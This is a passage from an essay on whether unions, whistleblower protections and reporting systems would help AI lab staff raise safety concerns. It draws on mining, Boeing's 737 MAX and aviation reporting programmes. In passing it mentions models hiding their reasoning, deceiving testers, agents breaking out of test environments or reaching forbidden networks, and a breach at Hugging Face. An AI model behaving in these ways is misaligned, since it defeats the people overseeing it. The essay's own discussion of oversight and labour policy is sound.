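Judges can only create such an exception when a suitable case comes before them, so the timing was hard to predict. Earlier research had found that neither politics nor the state of the economy explained the timing. This makes it less likely that some other change in the same states caused the fall in injuries. The evidence on how the exception may have reduced injuries is weaker. Employers outside construction seem to have complied better with safety rules after their state adopted it, but the improvement is clear only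 in some versions of the analysis.

State whistleblower statutes had a smaller and less certain effect on injuries than the court-made exception, and statutes protecting workers who claimed injury compensation had no detectable effect on average. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to weak penalties. Under the court-made exception, a worker could win punitive damages, which can far exceed lost pay, but most of the statutes did not allow them. The statutes that allowed them reduced injuries more. Federal law had already made it illegal to punish a worker for complaining to OSHA, but employers faced no fine for breaking it. In 1990, fewer than one in ten of the agency's inspectors thought workers could definitely complain without fear.

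The court-made exception reduced injuries more at employers with a union, even though many union contracts already forbade dismissal without good reason. Unions tell members about their rights and help them file claims, and employers take a right more seriously when workers are likely to use it.

In 1959, California became the first state to create a public-policy exception to at-will employment, so the exception already applies to staff at the labs there. It protects them only if they can point to an established public policy. A researcher who says that a lawful new model is too dangerous to release may not be able to name one.

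Lawsuits, like dismissals, can silence people. Many states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let courts quickly throw out lawsuits meant to stop someone from speaking about a matter of public concern. In *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, Bozos and colleagues compared workplaces of the same company in different states and found that injuries fell where such a law was in force. This finding has some bearing on non-disparagement clauses, although an employee who has signed one has agreed to stay silent, which makes it harder for her to get a lawsuit thrown out.

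### Whether anyone acts on the extra reports

Protection may also attract reports that are wrong. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) tested this in a laboratory experiment in which some participants played employees who could report misconduct and others played prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. Protecting whistleblowers led to more reports, but some of the extra reports were unfounded. The prosecutors then became less inclined to investigate, which undid part of the benefit.

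Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's safety committee gets 10 reports a year, of which 8 are sound. After the lab introduces strong protection, the committee gets 40, of which 16 are sound. It now receives twice as many sound reports, but the share of reports that are sound has fallen from 80% to 40%. If its members respond by reading reports less carefully, they may catch fewer problems than before.

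Weak reports did not crowd out strong ones when complaints rose after unemployment benefits increased, since the number of violations rose too. The main difference between OSHA and a lab committee may be that OSHA's inspectors can visit a factory and check whether a machine is missing a guard. A committee that receives a warning about hidden reasoning may have no comparable way to check it, so weak reports could crowd out strong ones more easily.

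### Workers on the board

A seat on the board would give employees regular access to people who can stop a project. Google's staff asked for one during the 2018 walkout and did not get it. Germany and Finland have required such seats at many companies, and changes in their laws let researchers compare companies with and without them.

German law required many smaller stock corporations to let workers elect a third of the supervisory board. A reform abolished this requirement for corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares companies founded shortly before and after the change. Worker directors had no effect on wages or on workers' share of the company's income. If anything, companies with worker directors invested more, contrary to the common fear that such directors deter investors.

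Finland introduced worker representation in 1991 for companies with at least 150 employees. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found no change in how many workers quit, even though Hirschman's theory predicts that workers with a voice will quit less often. Job security, health, pay and workers' own ratings of their jobs improved slightly or not at all. Interviews and surveys suggested that the representatives mostly helped staff and managers share information, and gained little power over decisions.

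Neither study measured whether workers reported more dangers, so both are only indirect evidence about safety. Worker directors were also in the minority in both countries. The Finnish result suggests that a lone staff director at a lab could tell the board things that executives had left out, which might have helped OpenAI's independent directors before 2023. But that director would probably be outvoted on whether to delay a launch.

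### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

Boeing's engineers resemble AI researchers more closely than miners do, because they are scarce specialists and their employer's mistakes mostly kill other people. In the Seattle area they have a union, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), which was strong enough to hold a 40-day strike in 2000 and represented them throughout the development of the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

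Some staff had noticed problems in time. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found in its 2020 report that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Another engineer, Curtis Ewbank, said in an internal complaint after the crashes that managers had rejected a backup system for checking airspeed because of its cost and the pilot training it might require. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, worried that workers were exhausted and production was rushed. In the summer of 2018 he urged the head of the 737 programme, first by email and then in person, to stop the production line, but it kept running.

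The engineers also had a formal route to the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees do much of its certification work. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, who reported to its specialists, but since 2009 Boeing has chosen and managed them. In a company survey in 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and that the pilot had judged the result catastrophic. According to the House committee, several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but nobody told the agency.

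SPEEA could do little about this. It bargained over pay, benefits and lay-offs, while managers decided how to design the aircraft. Pierson was a manager, so the union did not represent him. A union can also only take up a danger that its members have recognised and told it about. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in its development, and few people understood both that change and MCAS's dependence on one sensor.

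Boeing also had strong commercial reasons not to listen. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, and drawing attention to MCAS could have led the FAA to demand that training. Protecting the engineers would not have changed this incentive.

After the crashes, Congress made it illegal for a manufacturer to interfere with employees who act for the FAA, and ordered an expert review of safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024, after reading more than 4,000 pages and interviewing more than 250 people. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety. Employees were confused about which reporting system to use and often did not learn what happened to their reports. Boeing had reorganised the unit that acts for the FAA so that managers had fewer chances to interfere, but the panel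 concluded that they could still retaliate through pay and through the ranking that determines who is laid off first.

A dispute that became public two months later shows what the union could add. SPEEA said that in 2022 two engineers who acted for the FAA had insisted that Boeing redo some earlier analysis on two other aircraft. The FAA supported them, and Boeing did the work. Both engineers then received poor performance reviews, which the union called retaliation. Boeing said its investigators had found no evidence of this but refused to give the union their report, so SPEEA filed a charge with the labour board to obtain it. The engineers had won the technical argument because a regulator agreed with them, and the union then challenged how Boeing had treated them. OpenAI's three dismissed researchers had no comparable regulator or union to support them.

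Boeing said in 2024 that reports to its internal Speak Up system had risen by more than 500% since a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight that January. The company presented this as a sign of growing trust. That may be right but, as with the injury totals in the coal mines, the rise could also mean that there was more to report. Staff may also have realised that managers were finally under pressure to respond.

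### Reporting run jointly by airline, union and regulator

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction about when to descend and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

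Two years later the FAA and NASA set up a national reporting system. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which removes their names before it shares anything. A pilot who files within ten days of breaking a rule by accident can usually avoid a penalty. The FAA chose NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences.

Since the 1990s many American airlines have also run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the union has a formal role. Suppose a pilot enters the wrong altitude into the autopilot and descends 800 feet too low. She files a report on what happened and why, normally within 24 hours. A committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA reads it. They try to agree on whether to accept the report and what to do next, such as giving her extra training or writing a clearer checklist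 for everyone.

If they accept it, the airline may not use her report to discipline her, and the FAA does not seek a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes, drug and alcohol use, deliberate falsehoods or intentional disregard for safety. The airline can also act on evidence it obtained independently, such as a passenger's complaint.

Pilots trust the committee because their union is on it. The airline learns about mistakes it would otherwise never hear of, and the FAA can check that the airline fixes the cause. But the arrangement lasts only as long as the parties trust one another. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 because the company and the union could not agree on when the airline could still discipline a pilot.

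Nobody has measured how many lives these programmes have saved. Fatal accidents on American airlines became much rarer after the 1990s, but cockpit warning systems and training improved over the same years. In 2009 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA was making too little use of the reports to spot nationwide trends.

The 737 MAX also exposed a limit of the national system. In November 2018, between the two crashes, an American captain filed a report calling the aircraft's flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". At least two other crews reported that month that the nose had dropped unexpectedly. The reports were in the database, where journalists later found them, but the aircraft kept flying until after the second crash.

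### How far the evidence carries over to AI labs

AI researchers differ from the workers in these studies in who would be harmed, what evidence they can offer, and who could make the company act.

| | Who is mainly at risk | What a worker can point to | Who can force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal miners | The miners | Gas, a weak roof, past deaths | Federal inspectors, and in some mines the union |
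| Airline pilots | Passengers and crew | A specific event on a specific flight | The FAA |
| Boeing's engineers | Passengers and crew | Test results and certification rules | The FAA, if it hears of the problem |
| AI researchers | Mostly the public | Test results, some incidents, disputed forecasts | Company leaders, and the state in limited cases |

Miners who demand a safer roof are protecting their own lives, so their union can expect their support even if it lowers their pay. At an AI lab, the danger is to everyone, while staff who own shares bear part of the cost of a delay. Some researchers believe that they and their families could die, as Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% implies. But each of them bears only a tiny part of the total risk, and a colleague who thinks the risk is negligible sees only the financial loss. A union at a lab might therefore be more divided over safety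 than the miners' union was.

The evidence a worker can offer matters just as much. An inspector who receives a complaint about methane can measure it, and everyone agrees that too much of it can cause an explosion. When Balesni warned about models that hide their reasoning, he was predicting a harm that had not happened, and qualified colleagues disagreed about how likely it was. More protection would let more people make such predictions, but would not help anyone decide which are right.

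Some concerns at a lab, though, are about specific events, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment, a team skipping a safety test or a model being caught deceiving a tester. A colleague can check the logs to see whether these happened, much as the airline's committee can check an altitude. At least one such danger now has a precedent, in the Hugging Face breach. The results from aviation probably apply best to reports of this kind, and least to arguments over whether a lab should build a certain type of model at all.

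The largest difference between these industries and AI labs is that the labs have no routine inspections. Several of the strongest results depend on a regulator that can enter a workplace and impose a penalty. OSHA found more violations when unemployment benefits were higher because it followed up workers' complaints, and Boeing's two engineers prevailed in 2022 because the FAA could insist. The outside evaluators at OpenAI work on terms the company agreed to, and they cannot fine it or stop a launch. California's Attorney General can seek penalties but has no inspectors who routinely visit labs.

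The finding that insecure people report less probably applies to AI labs better than the finding that unions save lives. Fear of dismissal works much the same way in any job, whereas the miners' union prevented deaths in an industry where people already knew the hazards and how to reduce them. The effect of insecurity on reporting may still be smaller for a lab's most sought-after researchers, who can find another job within days, and larger for annotators and staff on visas.

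Researchers could test this with a version of Morantz's method. Some dangerous events at a lab leave an automatic record, such as an alarm when an agent tries to reach a forbidden network. Others become known only if an employee reports them. If alarms go off equally often at two labs but staff at one report far fewer of the events that leave no automatic record, those staff are probably keeping quiet. The labs hold the data for this comparison, but none is known to have published it.

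## Arguments for and against organising AI researchers

The miners' union needed decades to make its members measurably safer. Some people who want to organise AI researchers think there is only a year or two left to do it, because the researchers are building systems meant to replace themselves. Other people also fear AI but either doubt that a union would make a lab more careful or think that worried staff should leave.

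### The case for organising now

In November 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a detailed case for organising AI researchers. He starts from the scarcity of top researchers, arguing that if a dozen threaten to walk out, a lab will want to negotiate whether or not the law requires it to. He does not expect staff to seek official recognition, and suggests that a group put off by the word "union" could call itself a research council.

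Such a group could demand that labs admit, by a fixed date, the outside evaluators they promised in September. It could ask how labs divide their computing power and how far AI has taken over the work of building AI. It could also contest dismissals like OpenAI's in October, which Alexander thinks rested on false accusations.

He also has an argument for staff who trust their leaders. Outsiders have little reason to trust a chief executive's promise to stop at some danger point, since nobody inside the company can enforce it. They would have more reason if a staff group could investigate and make trouble over a broken promise. The dispute over the computing power that OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, for example, became public only when the team's leaders resigned.

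The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, dismisses unenforceable promises as marketing. His main example is DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014. The founders turned down a Facebook offer that would have paid them twice as much, because Google agreed that no military would use their technology and that an ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence they built. The board met once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, the company raised their pay and share awards, and they stayed.

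Google therefore had most reason to pay the people best placed to enforce the agreement. A large group would cost more to win over, but Lovely also notes that big technology companies have mostly kept unions out by paying well.

### What unions may agree on when companies may not

Alexander's boldest claim is that unions could arrange a slowdown that antitrust law prevents AI labs from arranging themselves. Labs have some reason to fear that law. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to weigh public safety against competition. Two labs that agreed to delay a product for safety reasons could expect a similar ruling.

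Workers have an exemption from antitrust law. American courts used the law against unions in its early years, most famously in 1908 against hat makers who had organised a boycott. Congress responded in 1914 by declaring that human labour is not a commodity, and in 1932 it restricted court orders against strikes. In 1941 the Supreme Court read these laws together and held that a union's own actions are exempt so long as it pursues its members' interests and does not combine with non-labour groups, such as employers. The courts later developed a narrower exemption that protects some agreements between unions and employers over pay, hours and working conditions.

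Alexander imagines OpenAI telling its researchers to build a looped transformer, a design whose reasoning is harder to monitor. The staff object, and Altman replies that Anthropic will build one if OpenAI doesn't. So the OpenAI union asks its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike over the same design. If it would, both companies face the threat of a strike, and neither has to fear that the other will get ahead by building it.

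The plan has two legal weaknesses. One comes from a 1965 case in which a coal company accused the miners' union of agreeing with large mine owners to impose wages that small ones could not afford. The Supreme Court held that a union may independently seek the same terms from every employer, but loses its exemption from antitrust law if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on others. If Altman told the union he would accept the ban once Anthropic had accepted it, the union would be passing an offer from one competitor to another. He quite likely would say something like this, since he told staff in September that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals.

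The other weakness is what the agreement would cover. In a second case from 1965, the court exempted an agreement limiting the hours at which Chicago shops could sell fresh meat, because those hours were closely tied to the butchers' own working day. A ban on a model design is much harder to connect with anyone's working day.

Alexander accepts that his example may be borderline legal, especially if it looked like a private understanding between the two chief executives. He would still welcome the attempt, partly because he thinks AI might match people before a court case ended. A lab's lawyers would consider the longer term, since anyone the arrangement harmed could sue for three times their losses.

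He also notes that officially recognised unions get more protection from antitrust law but face closer scrutiny of whether they keep to workplace matters. The exemption is therefore most secure for demands with the least explicit connection to safety. For example, unions at two labs could each ask for a limit on testers' weekly hours before a launch, or for a minimum number of testers. Either demand would lengthen testing at both labs without looking much like an agreement about products.

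Another problem is that refusing to serve a particular customer can be an illegal boycott. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against a dockworkers' union whose members would not handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan. The Court held that the refusal was an illegal boycott of businesses that had no dispute with the union, and that a political motive did not excuse it. A union that stopped all work for the Pentagon to make a lab drop its contract might face the same objection.

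### How long researchers will be hard to replace

Lovely argued in May 2026 that AI workers' power is close to its highest point. Once AI can do AI research by itself, labs can buy chips to replace their most expensive staff. He thought this would happen later than the end of 2026, the date some people were then suggesting. Alexander thinks researchers could start to become obsolete in 2027.

By the labs' own figures, AI's role in their research is growing fast from a low base. Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But people supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, with people setting the priorities. According to Help Net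 Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

None of these figures measures how much a strike would hurt a lab. Automation could even strengthen some researchers' bargaining position for a while. For example, a lab might need 1,000 researchers to build its next model until AI agents allow 300 of them to do it. Before that change, a strike by 100 researchers would remove a tenth of the people the lab needed. Afterwards, it would remove a third of them if all the strikers were among the 300, but none if they were all among the other 700. Leverage would shift to fewer people before it disappeared, and the lab would know which researchers it needed to keep satisfied.

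If AI researchers will have power for only a short time, informal groups have an advantage over formal union campaigns. Union members at DeepMind's London office voted in May 2026 to seek recognition. By December, about 22 months after the drive began, the official ballot of the whole bargaining unit had not taken place. A formal campaign that began now might therefore finish after its members had lost much of their power.

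Lovely also sees limits to what staff can achieve while they have leverage. He thinks they can influence whether their employers sign military contracts, but does not expect them to stop the companies from automating human work, which is the companies' main goal. He thinks that would take a much broader public movement.

### Whether organised staff would want more caution

One participant in *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, an online discussion from before the release of GPT-5, had talked to employees of major labs and thought they were generally less concerned about safety than their managers. A participant in a similar discussion, *Unions for AI safety?*, recalled reading that people had left Google for companies like OpenAI because they found Google too slow and cautious. Staff who hold shares, as OpenAI's employees did in November 2023, have another reason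 to want speed.

The person who started the *Unions for AI safety?* discussion replied that the comparison should instead be between managers who have to bargain with a union and managers who do not, and thought the first group would be more cautious. That is right if the union can only block launches, because requiring a second approval cannot make a launch happen sooner. But a union can also press for a launch. The writer knew of no union that had put speed first, yet American construction unions campaigned for years for the Keystone XL oil pipeline because it would give their members work.

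A union's effect on safety depends largely on who joins. A participant in *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* pointed out that workers without share options gain little from fast progress and may lose their jobs to it. That describes data annotators and content moderators better than senior researchers. A union open to everyone would therefore probably be more cautious, but the company could easily replace many of its cautious members.

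Organised workers may also care more about issues other than safety, such as how AI is used. At Meta, British staff who objected to a data-collection programme called MCI joined a branch of the Communication Workers Union. They had hundreds of sign-ups within weeks, Tech Policy Press reports, and Meta said it would let employees pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* cites AI and immigration enforcement as the new reasons for Silicon Valley's staff to unionise. In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, the Alphabet Workers Union and several other groups urged Congress to protect privacy and to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

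Alexander's answer is to start where interests overlap. An AI that builds its successor threatens researchers' jobs as well as everyone's safety, so colleagues who don't believe in the danger might still support limits on such an AI. The alliance could be fragile, because a lab could offer generous pay-offs to those worried only about their jobs without reducing the danger. A more modest reply is that a union that never discusses loss of control can still make its members harder to dismiss, which makes it easier for them to speak about whatever worries them.

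Some of the most influential researchers could not join a union with legal protection, because American law counts them as supervisors. A researcher who directs fifty AI agents and no people would presumably still count as an employee. An informal association could also admit managers, but it must be careful about accepting help from the company, because American law forbids employers to control or finance a labour organisation. In 1992 the labour board struck down staff committees that an electronics firm had set up to discuss pay and attendance. A research council funded by a sympathetic lab might be struck down for the same reason.

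### What a strike or a slowdown could damage

Safety researchers are probably the people most willing to strike over safety. If 60 of them stopped work for a month while 600 colleagues carried on training the next model, the lab would lose a month of safety testing but make almost as much progress on the model. The strike would pressure the lab's leaders only if they were unwilling to launch without the missing tests.

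Strikers could try to stop only the dangerous work. DeepMind staff have considered something similar, and Lovely quotes a Guardian report that they might avoid detection by continuing to make less important updates to Gemini. A secret slowdown would be a poor way to make a demand, because managers cannot respond to a protest they haven't noticed. US law also does not protect employees who stay at work but refuse some of their duties. A union could avoid this legal problem by asking everyone who trains new models to stop work completely, while staff who monitor existing models carried on. It would then need strong support from the staff who have the most to gain from rapid development.

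Slowing one lab may help another. If a careful lab is six months ahead of a careless one and a strike delays it by four, it has two months to make its system safe before the rival catches up. A participant in *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* therefore proposed an association across companies and countries, modelled on the scientists who organised after building the atomic bomb, which would not need a majority at any one employer. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff has since taken roughly this form. But even Alexander says that Meta or the Chinese lab DeepSeek could build a design that unions at OpenAI and Anthropic had blocked. He hopes an agreement between unions would become an industry standard or a starting point for governments, but that is much less certain than the delay.

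Cross-company organising also makes leaks more likely. In Alexander's example, OpenAI's researchers could not easily ask Anthropic's staff about a looped transformer without revealing that OpenAI wanted one, and OpenAI has already dismissed three people whom it suspected of discussing its designs with an outsider. Unions could reduce the risk by agreeing on general limits in advance, such as refusing to build any model whose reasoning people cannot monitor, so that nobody would have to reveal a particular company's plans. Some leaks also happen because staff see no other way to be heard. A group with influence might prevent a few of these, though it is unclear whether it would prevent more leaks than it caused.

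### Quitting or staying

Alexander came to the subject of unions through an argument about quitting, which he published on the forum LessWrong as *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness". According to his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters think safety-minded staff should leave the labs even if they work on making AI safe, and even if they believe their employer is better than its competitors.

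Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen. His fallback, Plan C, is for the more careful labs to stay ahead and stop just before AI becomes truly dangerous. They would use their lead to make the system safe, and release it before less careful companies caught up. This plan requires people inside those labs who understand the danger, and he fears that calls to quit would drive them out.

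Mowshowitz agrees that it makes sense to prepare for Plan C in case a pause fails, but he disagrees about the effect of resignations. He thinks they plainly work when people raise the alarm as they leave, and he expects a moderate number of them to help both plans. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a moral objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and Plan C fails that test. If everyone followed it, every lab that believes itself the careful one would have a reason to race, which would create the situation that Plan C is meant to survive.

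Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic is the best evidence for resigning publicly. Fortune (2026) reported that within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account in public.

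But other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and much less effect. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026 and wrote that the "world is in peril", according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks Coxon's post spread because events that year, including the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's mathematical result on the Navier–Stokes equations, had already made more people outside the industry care about AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, add that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown kept attention rising. Someone who resigns in the hope of a similar response is therefore relying on good timing, and such resignations may become less newsworthy as more researchers resign.

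Employees who resign also give up whatever influence they had inside the company. In a LessWrong discussion titled *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, one participant suggested that staff should stop doing harmful work and wait to be fired. Another guessed that the company would rarely fire them, because it would not want to create a martyr, and would sideline them instead, leaving them with little influence and some social discomfort. They would keep their income but would not get the publicity of a resignation.

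Some people plan to stay at a lab and keep quiet until they see an emergency. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a career advice post, doubts that this works for a new recruit, because labs reserve their most sensitive information for senior people and will probably restrict it further as the danger grows. The insider can also sound the alarm only once, and the danger has to be clear enough for others to recognise.

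Someone who replied to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post urging lab staff to quit, warned that a replacement would probably do the work almost as well and care far less about the risk. This argument is hard to combine with the case for unions, because a lab has little to fear from a strike by researchers it can easily replace. If they are hard to replace, their resignations would slow the lab too. The two arguments can both be true only of different people, so a researcher deciding what to do needs to estimate how long her lab would take to replace her.

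Instead of resigning, staff could threaten to do so by signing a pledge to leave together if the company crossed a stated line, for instance by releasing a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. A trusted outsider could hold the names and tell the company only how many people had signed. Staff would then keep their bargaining power until the line was crossed. The line would be hard to choose, because a company could stay just within a precise one or dispute whether it had crossed a vague one. Staff with visas or large unvested holdings would also hesitate to sign, and leaders would know this.

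### Other ways to repair the path

A union is one of several ways to help workers' concerns influence decisions. The table lists five others and the step in that process that each would mainly fix.

| Design | Step it would mainly repair | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual right to refuse work | Acting on an objection without losing the job | Someone else does the work |
| Just-cause dismissal | Deciding to speak | Leaders hear the concern and disagree |
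| Staff-elected board seat | Reaching someone with authority | The other directors outvote the staff member |
| Direct line to outside evaluators | Getting someone competent to check the claim | The evaluators cannot stop a launch |
| Shares held in escrow | Deciding to speak | Staff still profit from a fast launch |

Since 1973, American federal law has protected many health workers who refuse to take part in abortions, while other staff at the same hospitals may still perform them. A similar right to refuse work at an AI lab would protect the objector's conscience more reliably than it would change the project. It would influence leaders more if the lab had to tell directors how many people had refused each project, because 40 refusals on one training run would be hard to ignore. The right would also have to cover pay and promotion, or managers could sideline the people who used it.

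A just-cause rule requires an employer to give a fair reason for a dismissal and be able to prove it. Many union contracts contain one, usually with a neutral arbitrator to settle disputes. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to tell its three researchers exactly what they had done, and an arbitrator could have examined the secret evidence in private. If OpenAI had proof of a leak, it would have won, and its remaining staff would have known what was not allowed.

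A director elected by staff could tell the board what executives had left out. But worker directors in Germany and Finland have gained little power over decisions, and if OpenAI's staff had elected a director in November 2023, that director would very likely have voted to bring Altman back.

Outside evaluators can test a researcher's claim. If she suspects that a model is deceiving its testers, she could show the evaluators where to look, and their finding would carry more weight than her suspicion. OpenAI's agreements with four outside groups include terms for talking to employees. To be a dependable way to raise concerns, these channels would have to stay open after a project ended and protect employees who turned out to be mistaken.

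In escrow, an independent third party holds an asset until agreed conditions are met. If employees' shares were held this way, a lab could not cancel them or block their sale to punish a critic, as OpenAI's old exit terms allowed. Escrow could also let shares keep vesting for a year after any dismissal the company could not justify. The imaginary researcher in the first section stayed silent because speaking had an expected cost of $80,000 and an expected benefit of $50,000. If $600,000 of her possible $800,000 loss were shares in escrow, her expected cost would fall to $20,000 and she would speak. Her shares might still be worth less after a delay, so she would keep a financial reason to avoid one.

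A researcher with several job offers could ask for just-cause terms and escrow in her own contract without a union, much as senior executives negotiate the terms of their departure. An annotator or a new graduate on a visa lacks that bargaining power, and would probably get the same terms only if colleagues whom the lab cannot replace demanded them for everyone.
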